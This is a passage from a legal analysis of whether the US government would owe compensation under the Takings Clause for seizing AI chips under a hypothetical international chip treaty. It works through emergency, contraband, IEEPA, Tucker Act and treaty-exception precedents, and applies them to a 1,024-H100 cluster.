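People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone could compare AI chips to the houses in the path of the London fire, and a court might accept that comparison in some circumstances. If officials discovered a hidden cluster in the middle of a training run, had strong evidence that the result would be catastrophic, and destroyed the machines that night, *Caltex* would give the government a serious defense.

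An orderly collection of chips would be much harder to defend this way. In *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (Benson 2013), the owners of private woodland sued because the Forest Service had deliberately burned 1,782 acres of their timber, which they valued at about $6.6 million, to deprive a wildfire of fuel. The government argued that it never had to pay for damage done while fighting a fire. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, disagreed. To avoid paying, the government had to show an actual emergency, an imminent danger and a response that was actually necessary. Only about 2 percent of the surrounding national forest had been burning, and Judge Benson asked why the government could not have sacrificed its own trees instead.

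A chip treaty would take months to negotiate and approve, and the MIRI draft would then allow another 120 days and leave much of the hardware running. A danger that permits such a timetable is hard to call imminent in the sense of *TrinCo*, however grave it may be. An owner could also point out that the Manila terminals were about to fall to the Japanese anyway, whereas a data center would have kept earning money.

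The scope of the emergency rule is still unsettled. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit's *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* denied compensation to a shop owner whose premises the police had wrecked with dozens of tear gas canisters while pursuing an armed fugitive. According to Bond Case Briefs' *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025), the court held that the destruction was necessary to protect the public. A year earlier, in a statement on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baker v. City of McKinney*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor had written that the Court "has yet to squarely address" whether the government can use its police power, its general authority to protect public safety, to make individuals bear such losses. The *Pena v. City of Los Angeles Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the justices to decide whether public necessity is an exception to the Takings Clause at all. The petition was still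 pending in late summer, according to The New Republic's *Will the Supreme Court Reject Police Militarization?*

### Lawful property that becomes illegal

Even without an emergency, the government could argue that it need not pay for contraband. Courts have recently considered this argument in cases over bump stocks, which let a semiautomatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In 2018, after a gunman using them killed 58 people in Las Vegas, a federal agency classified bump stocks as machine guns and gave owners ninety days to destroy them or hand them in.

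In *McCutchen v. United States* (Taranto, 2021), the Federal Circuit held that the bump stock owners were not entitled to compensation. Congress had banned most possession of machine guns in 1986, before these bump stocks existed, so the owners had always held them subject to that ban and to any valid interpretation of it. Judge Wallach, whose separate opinion appears on the Fed Circuit Blog, would have relied instead on the police power, which could cover far more kinds of property.

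In 2024, however, the Supreme Court held that bump stocks are not machine guns and struck down the rule. Owners then revived their claims. The government argued that it had not physically seized anything. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, Smith (2025) answered that a legal demand to destroy or surrender property is enough for a taking. He cited *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court required payment because raisin growers had to give the government part of their crop. The government withdrew its police power argument. In *Lane v. United States*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas also let a takings claim proceed.

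In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, Smith (2026) allowed a similar claim in June 2026 by a manufacturer that had destroyed more than 85,000 bump stocks. None of these rulings has yet awarded anyone money. Prost (2026) dismissed an appeal in the same case in August 2026 because other claims were still pending.

*McCutchen* would not help the government take existing chips without paying, because no law restricted the possession of large clusters when their owners bought them. But if Congress passed a law requiring owners to surrender covered clusters on demand, the government could cite *McCutchen* to argue that anyone who bought chips afterward had accepted that condition. Companies replace AI hardware every few years, so a law passed well before the treaty might considerably reduce the compensation owed.

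When Congress banned machine guns in 1986, it exempted those that people already lawfully owned, and Smith thinks it did so partly to avoid paying large sums in compensation. A similar exemption would not work in a chip treaty, because the treaty is meant to control existing chips.

An owner's best reply to the contraband argument is that the treaty would treat the chips as lawful property. The MIRI draft permits the same H100 in a monitored data center, or in a small office with fifteen others, so the danger comes from the number of chips and how people use them. If officials moved a company's processors to a government facility and kept them running, the government would be appropriating them for later use, which Vinson said the Army had not done in Manila. This reply is weaker if the government destroys the chips and gains nothing. The owner would then rely on the bump stock rulings and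 on *Turney*, where Madden suggested that even a government acting only to keep equipment out of the wrong hands should pay for the owner's loss.

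## The Iran hostage settlement (1981): executive agreements and the owner's right to sue

An owner who can prove a taking still needs a court that will hear the claim. Many American companies faced that problem in January 1981, when President Carter freed the Iran hostages through an executive agreement that ended the companies' lawsuits against Iran. He did not ask the Senate or Congress to approve it. The Supreme Court upheld his actions in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), but it also held that a company could sue the United States if the settlement had taken its property. The decision is probably the best precedent, though not a very good one, for a President who wants to collect chips by executive agreement.

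### The agreement that freed the hostages

Ten days after Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, Carter declared a national emergency and froze the Iranian government's property in the United States. The freeze covered nearly $6 billion, according to the Justice Department. Carter used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets the President control foreign-owned property during a declared emergency.

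Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, had studied sites for an Iranian nuclear power plant and said Iran still owed it about $3.4 million. It sued in California that December and obtained attachments, court orders that hold a defendant's property to pay a later judgment. Treasury regulations allowed such attachments on frozen Iranian property only under a license, which the government could revoke at any time.

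The United States and Iran reached a settlement, the Algiers Accords, through Algeria on January 19, 1981, and Iran released the hostages the next day. The United States promised to end American lawsuits against Iran, cancel the attachments and transfer the Iranian assets in American banks by July 19. The companies could take their claims to a new Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, and $1 billion of the Iranian money would go into an account at the Bank of England to pay the tribunal's awards. Carter canceled the attachments by executive order, and President Reagan suspended the lawsuits in February.

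Dames & Moore had meanwhile won its case against Iran but could not collect, so it sued the US government. The Supreme Court heard the second case on June 24 and ruled against the company eight days later, in time for the transfer deadline.

### What the emergency statute covered

Justice William Rehnquist's majority opinion dealt separately with the Iranian property and the lawsuits. He found that IEEPA gave Carter all the authority he needed over the property. The statute lets a President "direct and compel" the transfer, use or transportation of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest, and "nullify" other people's rights in it. Carter's orders on the property therefore belonged in the strongest of Justice Jackson's three categories. Rehnquist added that frozen assets give a President a "bargaining chip", which would be of little use if every creditor could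 attach some of the assets.

The company objected that Congress had withheld the power to take title to foreign property when it wrote IEEPA. Rehnquist agreed that the statute did not grant that power, but he thought a President could order a permanent transfer without it.

IEEPA did not authorize the suspension of the lawsuits, because a claim for an unpaid bill is not Iranian property. Reagan had also cited the Hostage Act of 1868, but it didn't authorize the suspension either, because Congress had passed it to deal with countries that refused to recognize the American citizenship of naturalized immigrants. Rehnquist relied instead on long practice. Presidents had settled Americans' claims against foreign governments by executive agreement since 1799, and at least ten times since 1952, including an $80 million settlement with China. Congress had created a commission in 1949 to distribute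 the money from such settlements, and had repeatedly amended the law as new settlements were made.

Congress had also shown that it could object to such settlements. In 1973 the government agreed to settle more than $105 million in claims against Czechoslovakia for $20.5 million, and Congress required it to renegotiate. Congress did not object to the Iran settlement, and Rehnquist took this as a further sign of consent. He then cited *The Schooner Peggy* to answer the complaint that Reagan had taken cases away from the courts. In his view, Reagan had changed the law that the courts applied, as the convention with France had done in 1801.

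Rehnquist stressed several times that the decision was narrow. He did not hold that a President can settle every claim against a foreign government, and he thought it important that the companies could take their claims to a tribunal in place of their lawsuits.

### Why the Court left the takings claim for later

Dames & Moore also argued that suspending its lawsuit took its property. Both sides agreed that it was too early to decide this, since the tribunal might still award the company everything it was owed. But Rehnquist thought the Court had to decide immediately whether the company could sue the United States if the tribunal awarded less. Quoting earlier cases, he wrote that the Constitution requires "reasonable, certain and adequate provision for obtaining compensation" at the time of a taking. He concluded that the company would be able to sue in the Court of Claims.

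The majority held that the canceled attachments were not property for which the government had to pay, because the company had obtained them under a revocable license. Justice Lewis Powell disagreed and would have left that question open too. He wrote that the government must pay when it uses the lawful claims of "a relatively few persons" as bargaining chips in foreign policy. Justice John Paul Stevens thought a taking so unlikely that the Court should not have discussed the later lawsuit.

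A chip owner could use both parts of this reasoning. A company that bought a processor outright does not hold it under a revocable license, and the requirement of adequate provision for compensation applies at least as strongly to hardware as to a lawsuit.

### From settling claims to collecting equipment

When the Bush administration relied on *Dames & Moore* in *Medellín*, Roberts answered that the claims cases concerned only executive agreements that settle civil claims between Americans and foreign governments or foreign nationals. Presidents had long made such agreements, and Congress had generally accepted them. But nobody could point to a similar practice of presidents ordering states to reopen criminal convictions.

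The same answer would work against a President who ordered companies to hand over their chips under an executive agreement with China. Presidents have no long practice of collecting Americans' equipment this way, and Truman lost in *Youngstown* when he tried to seize private industrial property on his own authority. A claims settlement also starts from a dispute between an American and a foreign government. A company with processors in Virginia ordinarily has no such dispute with China, so the President has no claim to settle.

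IEEPA would help the President more, but mainly with foreign-owned chips. If a Chinese company owned servers in California, a President who had declared a suitable emergency could plausibly order their transfer to a monitored facility. Taking title to the servers would be harder, because the power to confiscate foreign property, which Congress added in 2001, applies only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only to the property of foreigners who took part.

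The statute is hard to apply to an American company's chips, because the property must involve a foreign interest. Government lawyers would look for one, such as a foreign bank's lien on the servers or a Chinese customer's lease on particular machines. Either might be enough, since the statute covers "any interest". A few foreign shareholders would be a much weaker basis. The statute probably wouldn't cover an American university that paid for its own seventeen H100s.

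### The tariff decision of 2026

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of IEEPA in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, then used the statute to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country, including a rate that at one point reached 145 percent on most Chinese goods. The government relied on the President's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The Court held, six to three, that this power did not include tariffs.

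Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that Congress gives the executive power to regulate many things without letting it tax them. The government also cited *Dames & Moore*, which Roberts called "exceedingly narrow". He thought that case, if anything, favored the importers, because even there the Court had refused to read IEEPA's wording to cover the suspension of lawsuits.

The ruling leaves the President's power over Chinese-owned servers largely intact. Roberts distinguished tariffs, which raise revenue, from the statute's other powers, such as blocking imports and prohibiting transactions, and declined to define everything that "regulate" might cover. An order to move a foreign company's hardware would rely on the words "direct and compel", which the decision did not narrow.

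An attempt to collect American-owned chips under IEEPA now looks considerably harder to defend. Roberts described the statute's verbs as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and a domestic data center may be neither. He also treated the lack of any earlier IEEPA tariffs as strong evidence that the power did not exist. As far as anyone has shown, no President has used IEEPA to collect Americans' machines generally either.

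The six justices differed on some of the reasoning. Roberts and two others also applied the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before the executive exercises a power of vast economic or political importance. They saw no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. Justice Elena Kagan and the other two thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. A chip owner could make either argument, and the argument from an ordinary reading would be fairly easy because the statute requires a foreign interest.

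### Suing under the Tucker Act

If officials took the chips under a treaty or statute, the owner would normally sue under the Tucker Act, which waives the government's immunity from money claims founded on the Constitution. Claims above $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, where a judge decides them without a jury, and the Federal Circuit hears appeals. The owner has six years to file. The owner would have to prove that the government took the property and what it was worth, but not that anyone acted wrongfully.

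If the owner wins, the money comes from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation that Congress created in 1956 to pay court judgments against the United States and later extended to Justice Department settlements. It has no overall limit, and Congress does not vote on individual payments. The merchants with French spoliation claims had no such fund. The Fund also weakens Justice Douglas's argument in *Youngstown* (1952) that only Congress can authorize a seizure because only Congress can pay for it. Congress has now provided the money in advance for an owner who wins in court.

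But the Judgment Fund pays only after a judgment or a settlement of litigation, so officials could not use it to pay every owner in advance. Congress could also change the fund. And courts have been wary of letting executive officials create large debts this way. In *Bell Atlantic v. FCC* (1994), the D.C. Circuit refused to read a general statute as letting regulators make telephone companies house their competitors' equipment, partly because the resulting takings claims would have exposed the Treasury to liability that Congress had not clearly approved. A judge might read an ambiguous chip clause narrowly for the same reason, since a few large data centers could produce claims worth many billions of dollars.

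### The treaty exception

Even where the Tucker Act would allow a suit, 28 U.S.C. § 1502 bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing any claim "growing out of or dependent upon any treaty entered into with foreign nations", unless Congress provides otherwise. Read literally, this could shut out every owner who lost chips under a chip treaty, because the government would not have taken them without the treaty.

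The Supreme Court read the exception more narrowly in *United States v. Weld* (1888). Britain had paid the United States for damage done by Confederate warships built in British yards, under an arbitration set up by treaty. Congress then passed laws to distribute the money, and Weld sued for a larger share. Although there would have been no money without the treaty, the Court let the suit proceed because Weld's right to a share came from the acts of Congress. For the exception to apply, the right itself must "derive its life and existence" from a treaty.

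The U.S. Court of Claims' *S. N. T. Fratelli Gondrand v. United States* (1964) applied this test to a claim over property. An Italian freight company sought about $1.3 million for vehicles, piping and other goods that Americans had removed from its yards in Eritrea during the Second World War. Italy had waived its citizens' claims for such losses in the 1947 peace treaty, and the government argued that § 1502 therefore prevented the court from hearing the case. Judge Davis disagreed because the company based its claim on the Constitution, contract law and the laws of war, and only the government relied on the treaty. The exception concerns the plaintiff's claim, so it does not apply just because the government uses a treaty as a defense.

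A chip owner's claim would have the same structure. The owner would argue that it owned the processors, that the government took them, and that the Fifth Amendment requires payment. The government would have acted because of the treaty, but the owner's right to compensation would come from the Constitution. *Dames & Moore* directly supports this conclusion, because the government conceded there that the treaty exception would not prevent the company from suing, and the Court agreed, citing *Weld*.

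An owner could still lose this advantage by basing the claim on the treaty. Suppose the treaty promised owners the replacement cost of their hardware, which might be well above its market value. A suit for the difference would depend on the treaty's promise, so the exception would probably bar it. The owner would do better to ask for just compensation and leave the treaty out of the complaint as far as possible.

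*Gondrand* also shows that a foreign owner's government can waive the owner's claim. The Italian company got past the exception but lost, partly because the waiver in the peace treaty was valid. (The company had also sued too late, and the court found that Britain, as the occupying power, had taken the goods.) China could similarly waive its companies' claims against the United States in a chip treaty. An American owner is in a stronger position, because the United States would be waiving a constitutional claim against itself.

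Senior Judge Bennett took a much broader view of the exception in his concurrence in the Federal Circuit's *Belk v. United States* (1988). He thought that § 1502 barred a takings claim by former hostages in Iran because the claim depended on the Algiers Accords. He counted executive agreements as treaties for this purpose, citing a footnote in *Hughes Aircraft Co. v. United States* (1976). But no other judge joined him, neither side had briefed the point, and he did not discuss the passage in *Dames & Moore* where the Supreme Court had rejected the same objection to a claim over the same agreement. The Court had itself cited *Hughes Aircraft* to support letting such a claim go forward.

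### Christoffer Hannevig's ships

*Hannevig*, which Madden had mentioned in *Seery*, is more troubling for owners than Bennett's concurrence. In that case, the treaty itself closed the court.

Christoffer Hannevig, a Norwegian shipping magnate, had ordered many cargo ships from yards in Delaware and New Jersey. In August 1917, the US government requisitioned the contracts, as it did with those of the Russian company in *Russian Volunteer Fleet*. Thirty years later he sued in the Court of Claims for about $6.7 million. While his suit was pending, the Senate approved a convention with Norway specifically about his claim. Under it, the two governments would exchange evidence and try to agree on a settlement. If they failed, they could send the dispute to the Court of Claims, but only with Congress's permission.

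In *Hannevig v. United States* (1949), Judge Littleton dismissed the suit, and all four of his colleagues agreed. He reasoned that the government can withdraw its consent to be sued at any time, and that a ratified treaty can do this as effectively as an act of Congress. Hannevig objected that the convention was not self-executing. Littleton replied that the convention dealt specifically with Hannevig's claim and needed no further legislation to move the claim from the court to diplomacy.

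After diplomacy failed, Congress eventually allowed the governments to refer the dispute to the U.S. Court of Claims. Norway asked for about $25 million on behalf of Hannevig, who had died by then. The court rejected the whole claim in 1959, more than forty years after the requisition. It found that nine of the eighteen contracts at issue had never existed, that the companies holding the other nine had already accepted payment and signed releases, and that the government had not requisitioned the shipyards.

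Chip negotiators could copy this arrangement. A self-executing clause might send all owners' claims to a commission or to talks between governments and bar courts from hearing those claims. In *Seery*, Madden thought Congress could probably still defeat a citizen's right to compensation by withdrawing the government's consent to be sued. If a treaty has the same force as a statute, as *Hannevig* holds, the President and two-thirds of the senators present could withdraw that consent without the House.

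### Does *Hannevig* survive?

Three later Supreme Court decisions make *Hannevig* look less secure, though none of them involved the federal government's immunity.

In *First English* (1987), the government argued that the Takings Clause limits officials but does not itself create a right to money, partly because governments are immune from suit. The Court rejected this and held that the Constitution itself requires payment for a taking. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), it held that the right to compensation arises as soon as the government takes property without paying. Rose Mary Knick had a small graveyard on her Pennsylvania farm, and her township required cemetery owners to let the public in during the day. The Court allowed her to sue in federal court without first seeking compensation in state court.

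*First English* and *Knick* do not fully resolve Littleton's objection. He argued that a court could not hear Hannevig's claim after the government had withdrawn its consent, even if Hannevig had a right to payment. The two decisions concerned a county and a township, which do not share the immunity of the United States.

In *DeVillier v. Texas* (2024), the Supreme Court considered whether property owners can sue directly under the Takings Clause when no statute gives them a right to sue. Richard DeVillier and more than 120 other landowners had sued Texas, blaming a barrier in the middle of a highway for flooding their property. The justices unanimously declined to decide the question because Texas law already let the landowners claim compensation. Justice Thomas observed that constitutional rights do not usually come with a right to sue. If a chip treaty kept an American's claim out of the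 Court of Federal Claims, the claimant therefore could not count on the Fifth Amendment alone for a right to sue in another court.

*Hannevig* is probably still good law for a case like Hannevig's. He was a foreigner, his own government had taken up his claim, and the convention gave him another route to payment, even if that route eventually failed. A clause that left an American owner with no way to seek payment would be much harder to reconcile with the statement in *Dames & Moore* that adequate provision for compensation must exist at the time of the taking. Judges would probably try to avoid the conflict by requiring unmistakable language. In *Preseault v. ICC* (1990), the Supreme Court said that Congress must show an "unambiguous intention" to withdraw the Tucker Act remedy, and there is no good reason to expect less clarity from a treaty. Article V of the MIRI draft, which has no procedure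 for owners, would fall far short of that standard. If the negotiators wrote a sufficiently clear clause, they would risk a court order stopping the collection itself.

The Marshall Islands provide the best modern evidence for the government's side. The United States tested nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958, and the islanders later sued for the taking of their property. According to *Juda v. United States*, the trial court ruled in 1985 that it could hear their takings claims under the Tucker Act. The United States and the new Marshallese government then settled all the claims under an agreement, approved by Congress, that set up a fund and a separate tribunal and barred American courts from hearing the cases. The tribunal later awarded far more than the fund could pay. The islanders sued again, and the Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal of their claims in 2009. The Justice Department's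 *Brief for the United States in Opposition* defended that result, and the Supreme Court declined to review it. Here too, a foreign government had settled its own people's claims and the agreement had provided another forum. But Congress as a whole had approved the bar on these suits, so the case does not show that the President and Senate could have imposed it alone.

### Why the hostages and the Libya claimants lost

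Access to a court does not guarantee payment. The Algiers Accords barred the hostages from suing Iran for their fourteen months of captivity and did not give them a tribunal, as they had the companies. Thirteen former hostages and two of their wives then sued the United States in *Belk* for taking their right to sue Iran, but they received no compensation from the suit.

The Federal Circuit ruled against the plaintiffs. Judge Friedman noted that the government had not physically invaded anyone's property, that Presidents had long settled such claims, and that the plaintiffs had not invested in their claims as they might have in a business. He also thought that the Accords had primarily benefited the hostages. The trial judge had said that the hostages would not have hesitated for "a millionth of a second" if offered freedom in exchange for the right to sue Iran. As a separate ground, the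 court held that judges should not review whether the President could have obtained better terms.

The Federal Circuit reached a similar result in *Alimanestianu v. United States* (2018), with far more money at stake. Mihai Alimanestianu died in the 1989 bombing of a French airliner, which the State Department concluded Libya had sponsored. In 2008, his family won a judgment of about $1.3 billion against Libya and several of its officials. Later that year, while an appeal was pending, the United States settled all such claims for $1.5 billion, and Congress restored Libya's immunity from suit. A federal commission awarded $10 million to Alimanestianu's estate and $200,000 to each of his children. The family sued the United States for the rest.

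According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States Off the Hook for Vacated Terror Judgment against Libya*, the trial judge was willing to treat the judgment as property even though Libya could still appeal, but she ruled that the government owed nothing for it. The Federal Circuit agreed with the outcome. The family relied on *Horne*, in which the Supreme Court required payment for raisins without weighing any other factors. Judge Clevenger answered that *Horne* applied to physical appropriation, and that ending a lawsuit was not physical. He therefore used the more flexible test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which considers the economic loss, the owner's reasonable investment expectations and the character of the government's action. Libya was immune when the bomb exploded, so the family could not reasonably have expected at that time to collect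 anything.

### A lawsuit and a machine

Almost every issue on which these claimants lost would favor a company that had to hand over its chips. The company would lose a physical object, so under *Horne* the government would have to pay without a court weighing any factors. The company would also have bought the processors as an investment and could show what they earned.

The government might use Friedman's point about beneficiaries to argue that a treaty preventing catastrophe benefits chip owners too. But the hostages received their own freedom, a benefit the general public did not receive. A chip treaty would protect the owner of a data center no more than it protected everyone else, and the owner would bear much more of the cost.

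Friedman's other ground for rejecting the hostages' claim would also be difficult for the government to use against a chip owner. He understood the hostages to be asking a court to second-guess the bargain with Iran. A chip owner could accept every term of the treaty and ask only for the value of seventeen used H100s on the day they were taken. The government would have a better chance of relying on *Belk* and *Alimanestianu* if it left the chips in place and restricted what the owner could do with them, because courts often apply the *Penn Central* test to such restrictions and might give the public interest in the treaty considerable weight.

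## Four versions of a chip treaty applied to one owner

Suppose an American company owns 1,024 Nvidia H100s, in 128 servers in one building. It refuses to move them or hand them over, and the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline for governments to gather such clusters passes. The consequences for the company then depend on the legal form of the chip treaty and on whether Congress has acted.

The cluster has 64 times the capacity at which the draft's controls begin, so the company has little hope of arguing that it is exempt. Judging by the drafters' estimate for sixteen H100s, the cluster could reach the banned scale of training in about eleven days. It might also be hard to find, since Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find data centers with 10,000 chips fairly easily but are unsure about those with 1,000.

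### What the cluster is worth

At the draft's 2025 price of $500,000 for sixteen H100s, the company's chips would be worth $32 million. The AI Hardware Price Index, introduced in Hashrate Index's *Announcement*, tracks vendors' asking prices for complete servers with eight H100s. In 2026, the median was $246,000 refurbished and $324,438 new, or about $31.5 million and $41.5 million respectively for 128 servers. The refurbished price is the better guide because the government would owe the company the value of used machines.

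These are asking prices, though, and the highest refurbished price was 1.73 times the lowest. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) cites a lower range from Compute Exchange, a trading platform, of $22,000 to $27,000 for each used H100 of the type in such servers. At those prices, the cluster would be worth between $22.5 million and $27.6 million. Hashrate Index's figure includes the rest of the server, which may explain part of the gap.

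A judge would prefer evidence of completed sales. Some should exist, since Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used chips in July and had received requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Old chips seem to have stayed useful despite the autumn's fall in technology shares. Nvidia's stock lost almost half its value after October, but renting an H100 cost nearly 60 percent more in late November than a year earlier, according to Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). About $31.5 million is therefore a reasonable figure for late 2026, but the government's expert would probably propose several million less.

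### Duties, seizure and payment under each version

| Version | Does the company have an enforceable duty? | Who could seize the chips or penalize the refusal? | Must the United States pay? | Where does the money come from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty worded like the MIRI draft | Probably not | Nobody, unless an existing statute applies | Only if officials take the chips anyway, and then probably | The Judgment Fund, after a lawsuit |
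| Treaty ordering owners to deliver their chips | Probably | A federal court, at the government's request; prosecutors could not charge the refusal as a crime | Yes | The Judgment Fund, unless Congress appropriates money earlier |
| Executive agreement by the President alone | Almost certainly not | Nobody, unless an existing statute applies | Only if officials take the chips anyway, and then probably | The Judgment Fund, after a lawsuit |
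| Treaty with implementing legislation | Yes | The agency that Congress names, the courts and, if Congress makes refusal a crime, prosecutors | Yes | An appropriation, or otherwise the Judgment Fund |

Under a treaty worded like the MIRI draft, the company could wait. The phrase "Each Party ensures" gives the task to the government and would probably fail the self-execution test in *Medellín*. On day 121 the United States might have broken its promise to China, but the company would not have broken any American law.

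Payment is the doubtful part of that row. If officials took the chips without authority, the government might argue that they had acted wrongfully on their own account and that the United States had taken nothing. *Hooe v. United States* (1910) supports this argument, since the Supreme Court denied compensation there for a use of private property that Congress had not authorized. But the Federal Circuit held in *Del-Rio Drilling Programs v. United States* (1998) that officials who act within the general scope of their duties can cause a taking even if they have misread the law. Officials who collected chips on the President's written instructions would probably meet that standard, so the company should be able to recover the value of anything it did not get back.

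A treaty that directly ordered owners to deliver their chips would put the company in a much weaker position. The Justice Department could ask a federal court to enforce the order. If the company defied the court, the judge could fine it for each day of delay, jail the responsible executives until they complied, or appoint someone else to move the servers at the company's expense. The table's answer is "probably" because no court seems to have enforced a treaty this way against an American who had bought ordinary goods. The company would argue that only Congress can authorize a compulsory purchase, and that its chips are a domestic matter that a treaty cannot govern.

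An executive agreement would give the President no more authority to seize American-owned chips than Truman had to seize the steel mills, unless a foreign interest in the servers brought them under IEEPA. If the company surrendered its chips under pressure from the President but without an order, it should reserve its claim to payment in writing, as the radar's owners did in *Turney*.

Implementing legislation would remove most of these doubts. The commerce power would almost certainly support a law covering a commercial cluster, and Congress could choose the agency, the penalties and the method of payment. The company and the government would then argue mainly about how much the government should pay.

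### Two lawsuits and a 120-day deadline

A company that wants to keep its chips would ask a federal district court for an injunction, a court order forbidding the seizure. It has to show that officials lack the authority to take the chips. If it wants to be paid for them, it would sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which could award it $31.5 million but could not order the government to return the servers.

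The steel case shows how fast courts can decide a challenge to authority. Truman ordered the seizure on April 8, 1952. A district judge ruled against him on April 29, and the Supreme Court did the same on June 2, fifty-five days after the seizure. At that pace, the courts could strike down an order under an executive agreement with two months of the 120 days left. But the steel companies did not get their mills back in April, because the appeals court suspended the judge's order while the case continued. A chip company could likewise win its first hearing and still lose its servers during the appeal.

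Most cases also move more slowly. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes a December 2025 suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a California law requiring AI developers to publish information about their training data. xAI claimed that the law took its trade secrets without payment. The judge refused a preliminary injunction on March 4 because xAI had not shown that such high-level disclosures threatened any secrets, and the company appealed. Even this early ruling took more than two months, over half the time the MIRI draft allows.

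To get a preliminary injunction, the chip company would have to show that it was likely to win and that money could not make up for losing its chips in the meantime. The judge would also weigh the public interest, and government lawyers would surely mention the eleven days. A cautious judge might leave the servers in the building but order the company to keep them switched off, with inspectors checking, until the court decided whether the seizure was lawful. The company would then keep its property but lose its income. The government would get most of the safety it wanted but miss its consolidation deadline.

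A claim for compensation would not ordinarily delay the seizure. The owners who gave up their bump stocks are still waiting for payment almost eight years after the ban. The company could likewise have to give up its servers within four months and receive a judgment, with interest, years later.

If the company wants to bring both lawsuits, it has to be careful about the order. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1500, the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a claim while the same plaintiff has a case about the same facts pending in another court. In *United States v. Tohono O'odham Nation* (2011), the Supreme Court applied this rule even though the two suits sought different remedies. A company that filed a takings claim a week after asking for an injunction could therefore have that claim dismissed. The company would usually be safer finishing the injunction case before filing the takings claim, since it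 has six years to claim compensation.

*If Anyone Builds It* mentions a staged schedule as an alternative, under which an owner would need to sue even sooner. Governments would gather clusters of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those of more than 10,000 in the next thirty. The largest owners would have less than half the time that the steel companies waited for their first ruling. The company with 1,024 chips would come later and might benefit from a larger owner's lawsuit.

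How the government pays can also affect whether it gets the chips on time. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients. Musser explains that the law gave the companies no way to claim compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent pesticide makers to arbitration over the value of their trade secrets. Musser recommends such a procedure for AI regulation because it makes a court less likely to strike down the whole law or to second-guess the amount of compensation.

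For chips, Congress could combine arbitration with a method the government already uses for land. Under the Declaration of Taking Act of 1931, the government becomes the owner as soon as it files a declaration and deposits its estimate of the price with the court. The landowner can apply for that money immediately and argue for more later. A similar rule for chips would let the government deposit, say, $25 million and collect the servers within the 120 days, and the company could pursue the remaining $6.5 million later. A treaty alone could establish the same procedure, but it could not provide the money for the deposit.

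### The raisin growers who refused

The owners in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) acted much like the company in this example. To keep raisin prices up, a federal program required the industry to set aside part of each year's crop for the government, 47 percent in one season and 30 percent in the next. Marvin and Laura Horne, who grew and processed raisins in California, refused to take part and turned away the trucks the government sent to collect the raisins. The Department of Agriculture then fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000.

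The Supreme Court ruled for the Hornes. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government has to pay when it takes possession of someone's goods, just as it does when it takes a home. The growers' right to a share of any profit the government made on the raisins did not change the result. Under this decision, the government would almost certainly have to pay if it ordered an owner to hand over servers permanently. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), discussing whether the government could take stock in AI companies, quotes Richard Epstein and Eduardo Peñalver, who disagree about most of takings law but agree that compensation must at least cover "outright confiscation of property".

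The Hornes also escaped the fine, but their case would be less useful to a chip company trying to avoid daily penalties. The Court had already found that the raisin statute barred the Hornes from suing in the Court of Federal Claims, so they could raise the Takings Clause as a defense against the fine. If the chip company could sue for the value of its servers, a judge would probably tell it to obey first and seek payment afterward. The defense would be much stronger if the treaty provided for taking the chips without compensation.

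The government might argue that giving up chips was a condition of permission to run AI hardware. It made a similar argument in *Horne*, citing *Monsanto*, where companies had to submit secret data before they could sell pesticides. Roberts answered that raisins are not dangerous pesticides and that "they are a healthy snack". If a treaty were based on the danger of superintelligence, AI chips would be closer to pesticides than to raisins. But the pesticide makers could sell their products after giving up the data, while a company that had to surrender its cluster would have no use for a permit to operate it.

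### Monitoring, relocation and destruction

The company's claim changes if, instead of requiring a permanent handover, the treaty leaves the servers in the building and under the company's ownership, with inspectors making sure that they only do permitted work. The company could still rent them out to run older models. A fully rented cluster would bring in about $21 million a year at $2.35 an hour per H100, which is what customers were paying on one-year contracts in March 2026, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. A court would apply the flexible *Penn Central* test to the restrictions on use, and the company would probably lose if it kept most of this income.

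An order to switch the servers off would be much harder to defend. Under what Musser calls the "total wipeout" rule, a regulation that eliminates all economically beneficial use of property counts as a taking without further balancing. The rule may not cover machines. In *Philip Morris*, one of the two judges in the majority wanted to apply it only to land, although he reached the same result under the *Penn Central* test.

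The company might also have a claim over the inspectors' presence. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California took farmers' property by allowing union organizers onto their farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, even though the farmers lost no land. Inspectors who stayed in a data center permanently would be a larger intrusion. The Court made an exception for many health and safety inspections required as a condition of a license or permit, and the government would try to bring chip monitoring under it. If the government failed, the award might be modest, since it would cover the value of access to the building and not the value of the chips.

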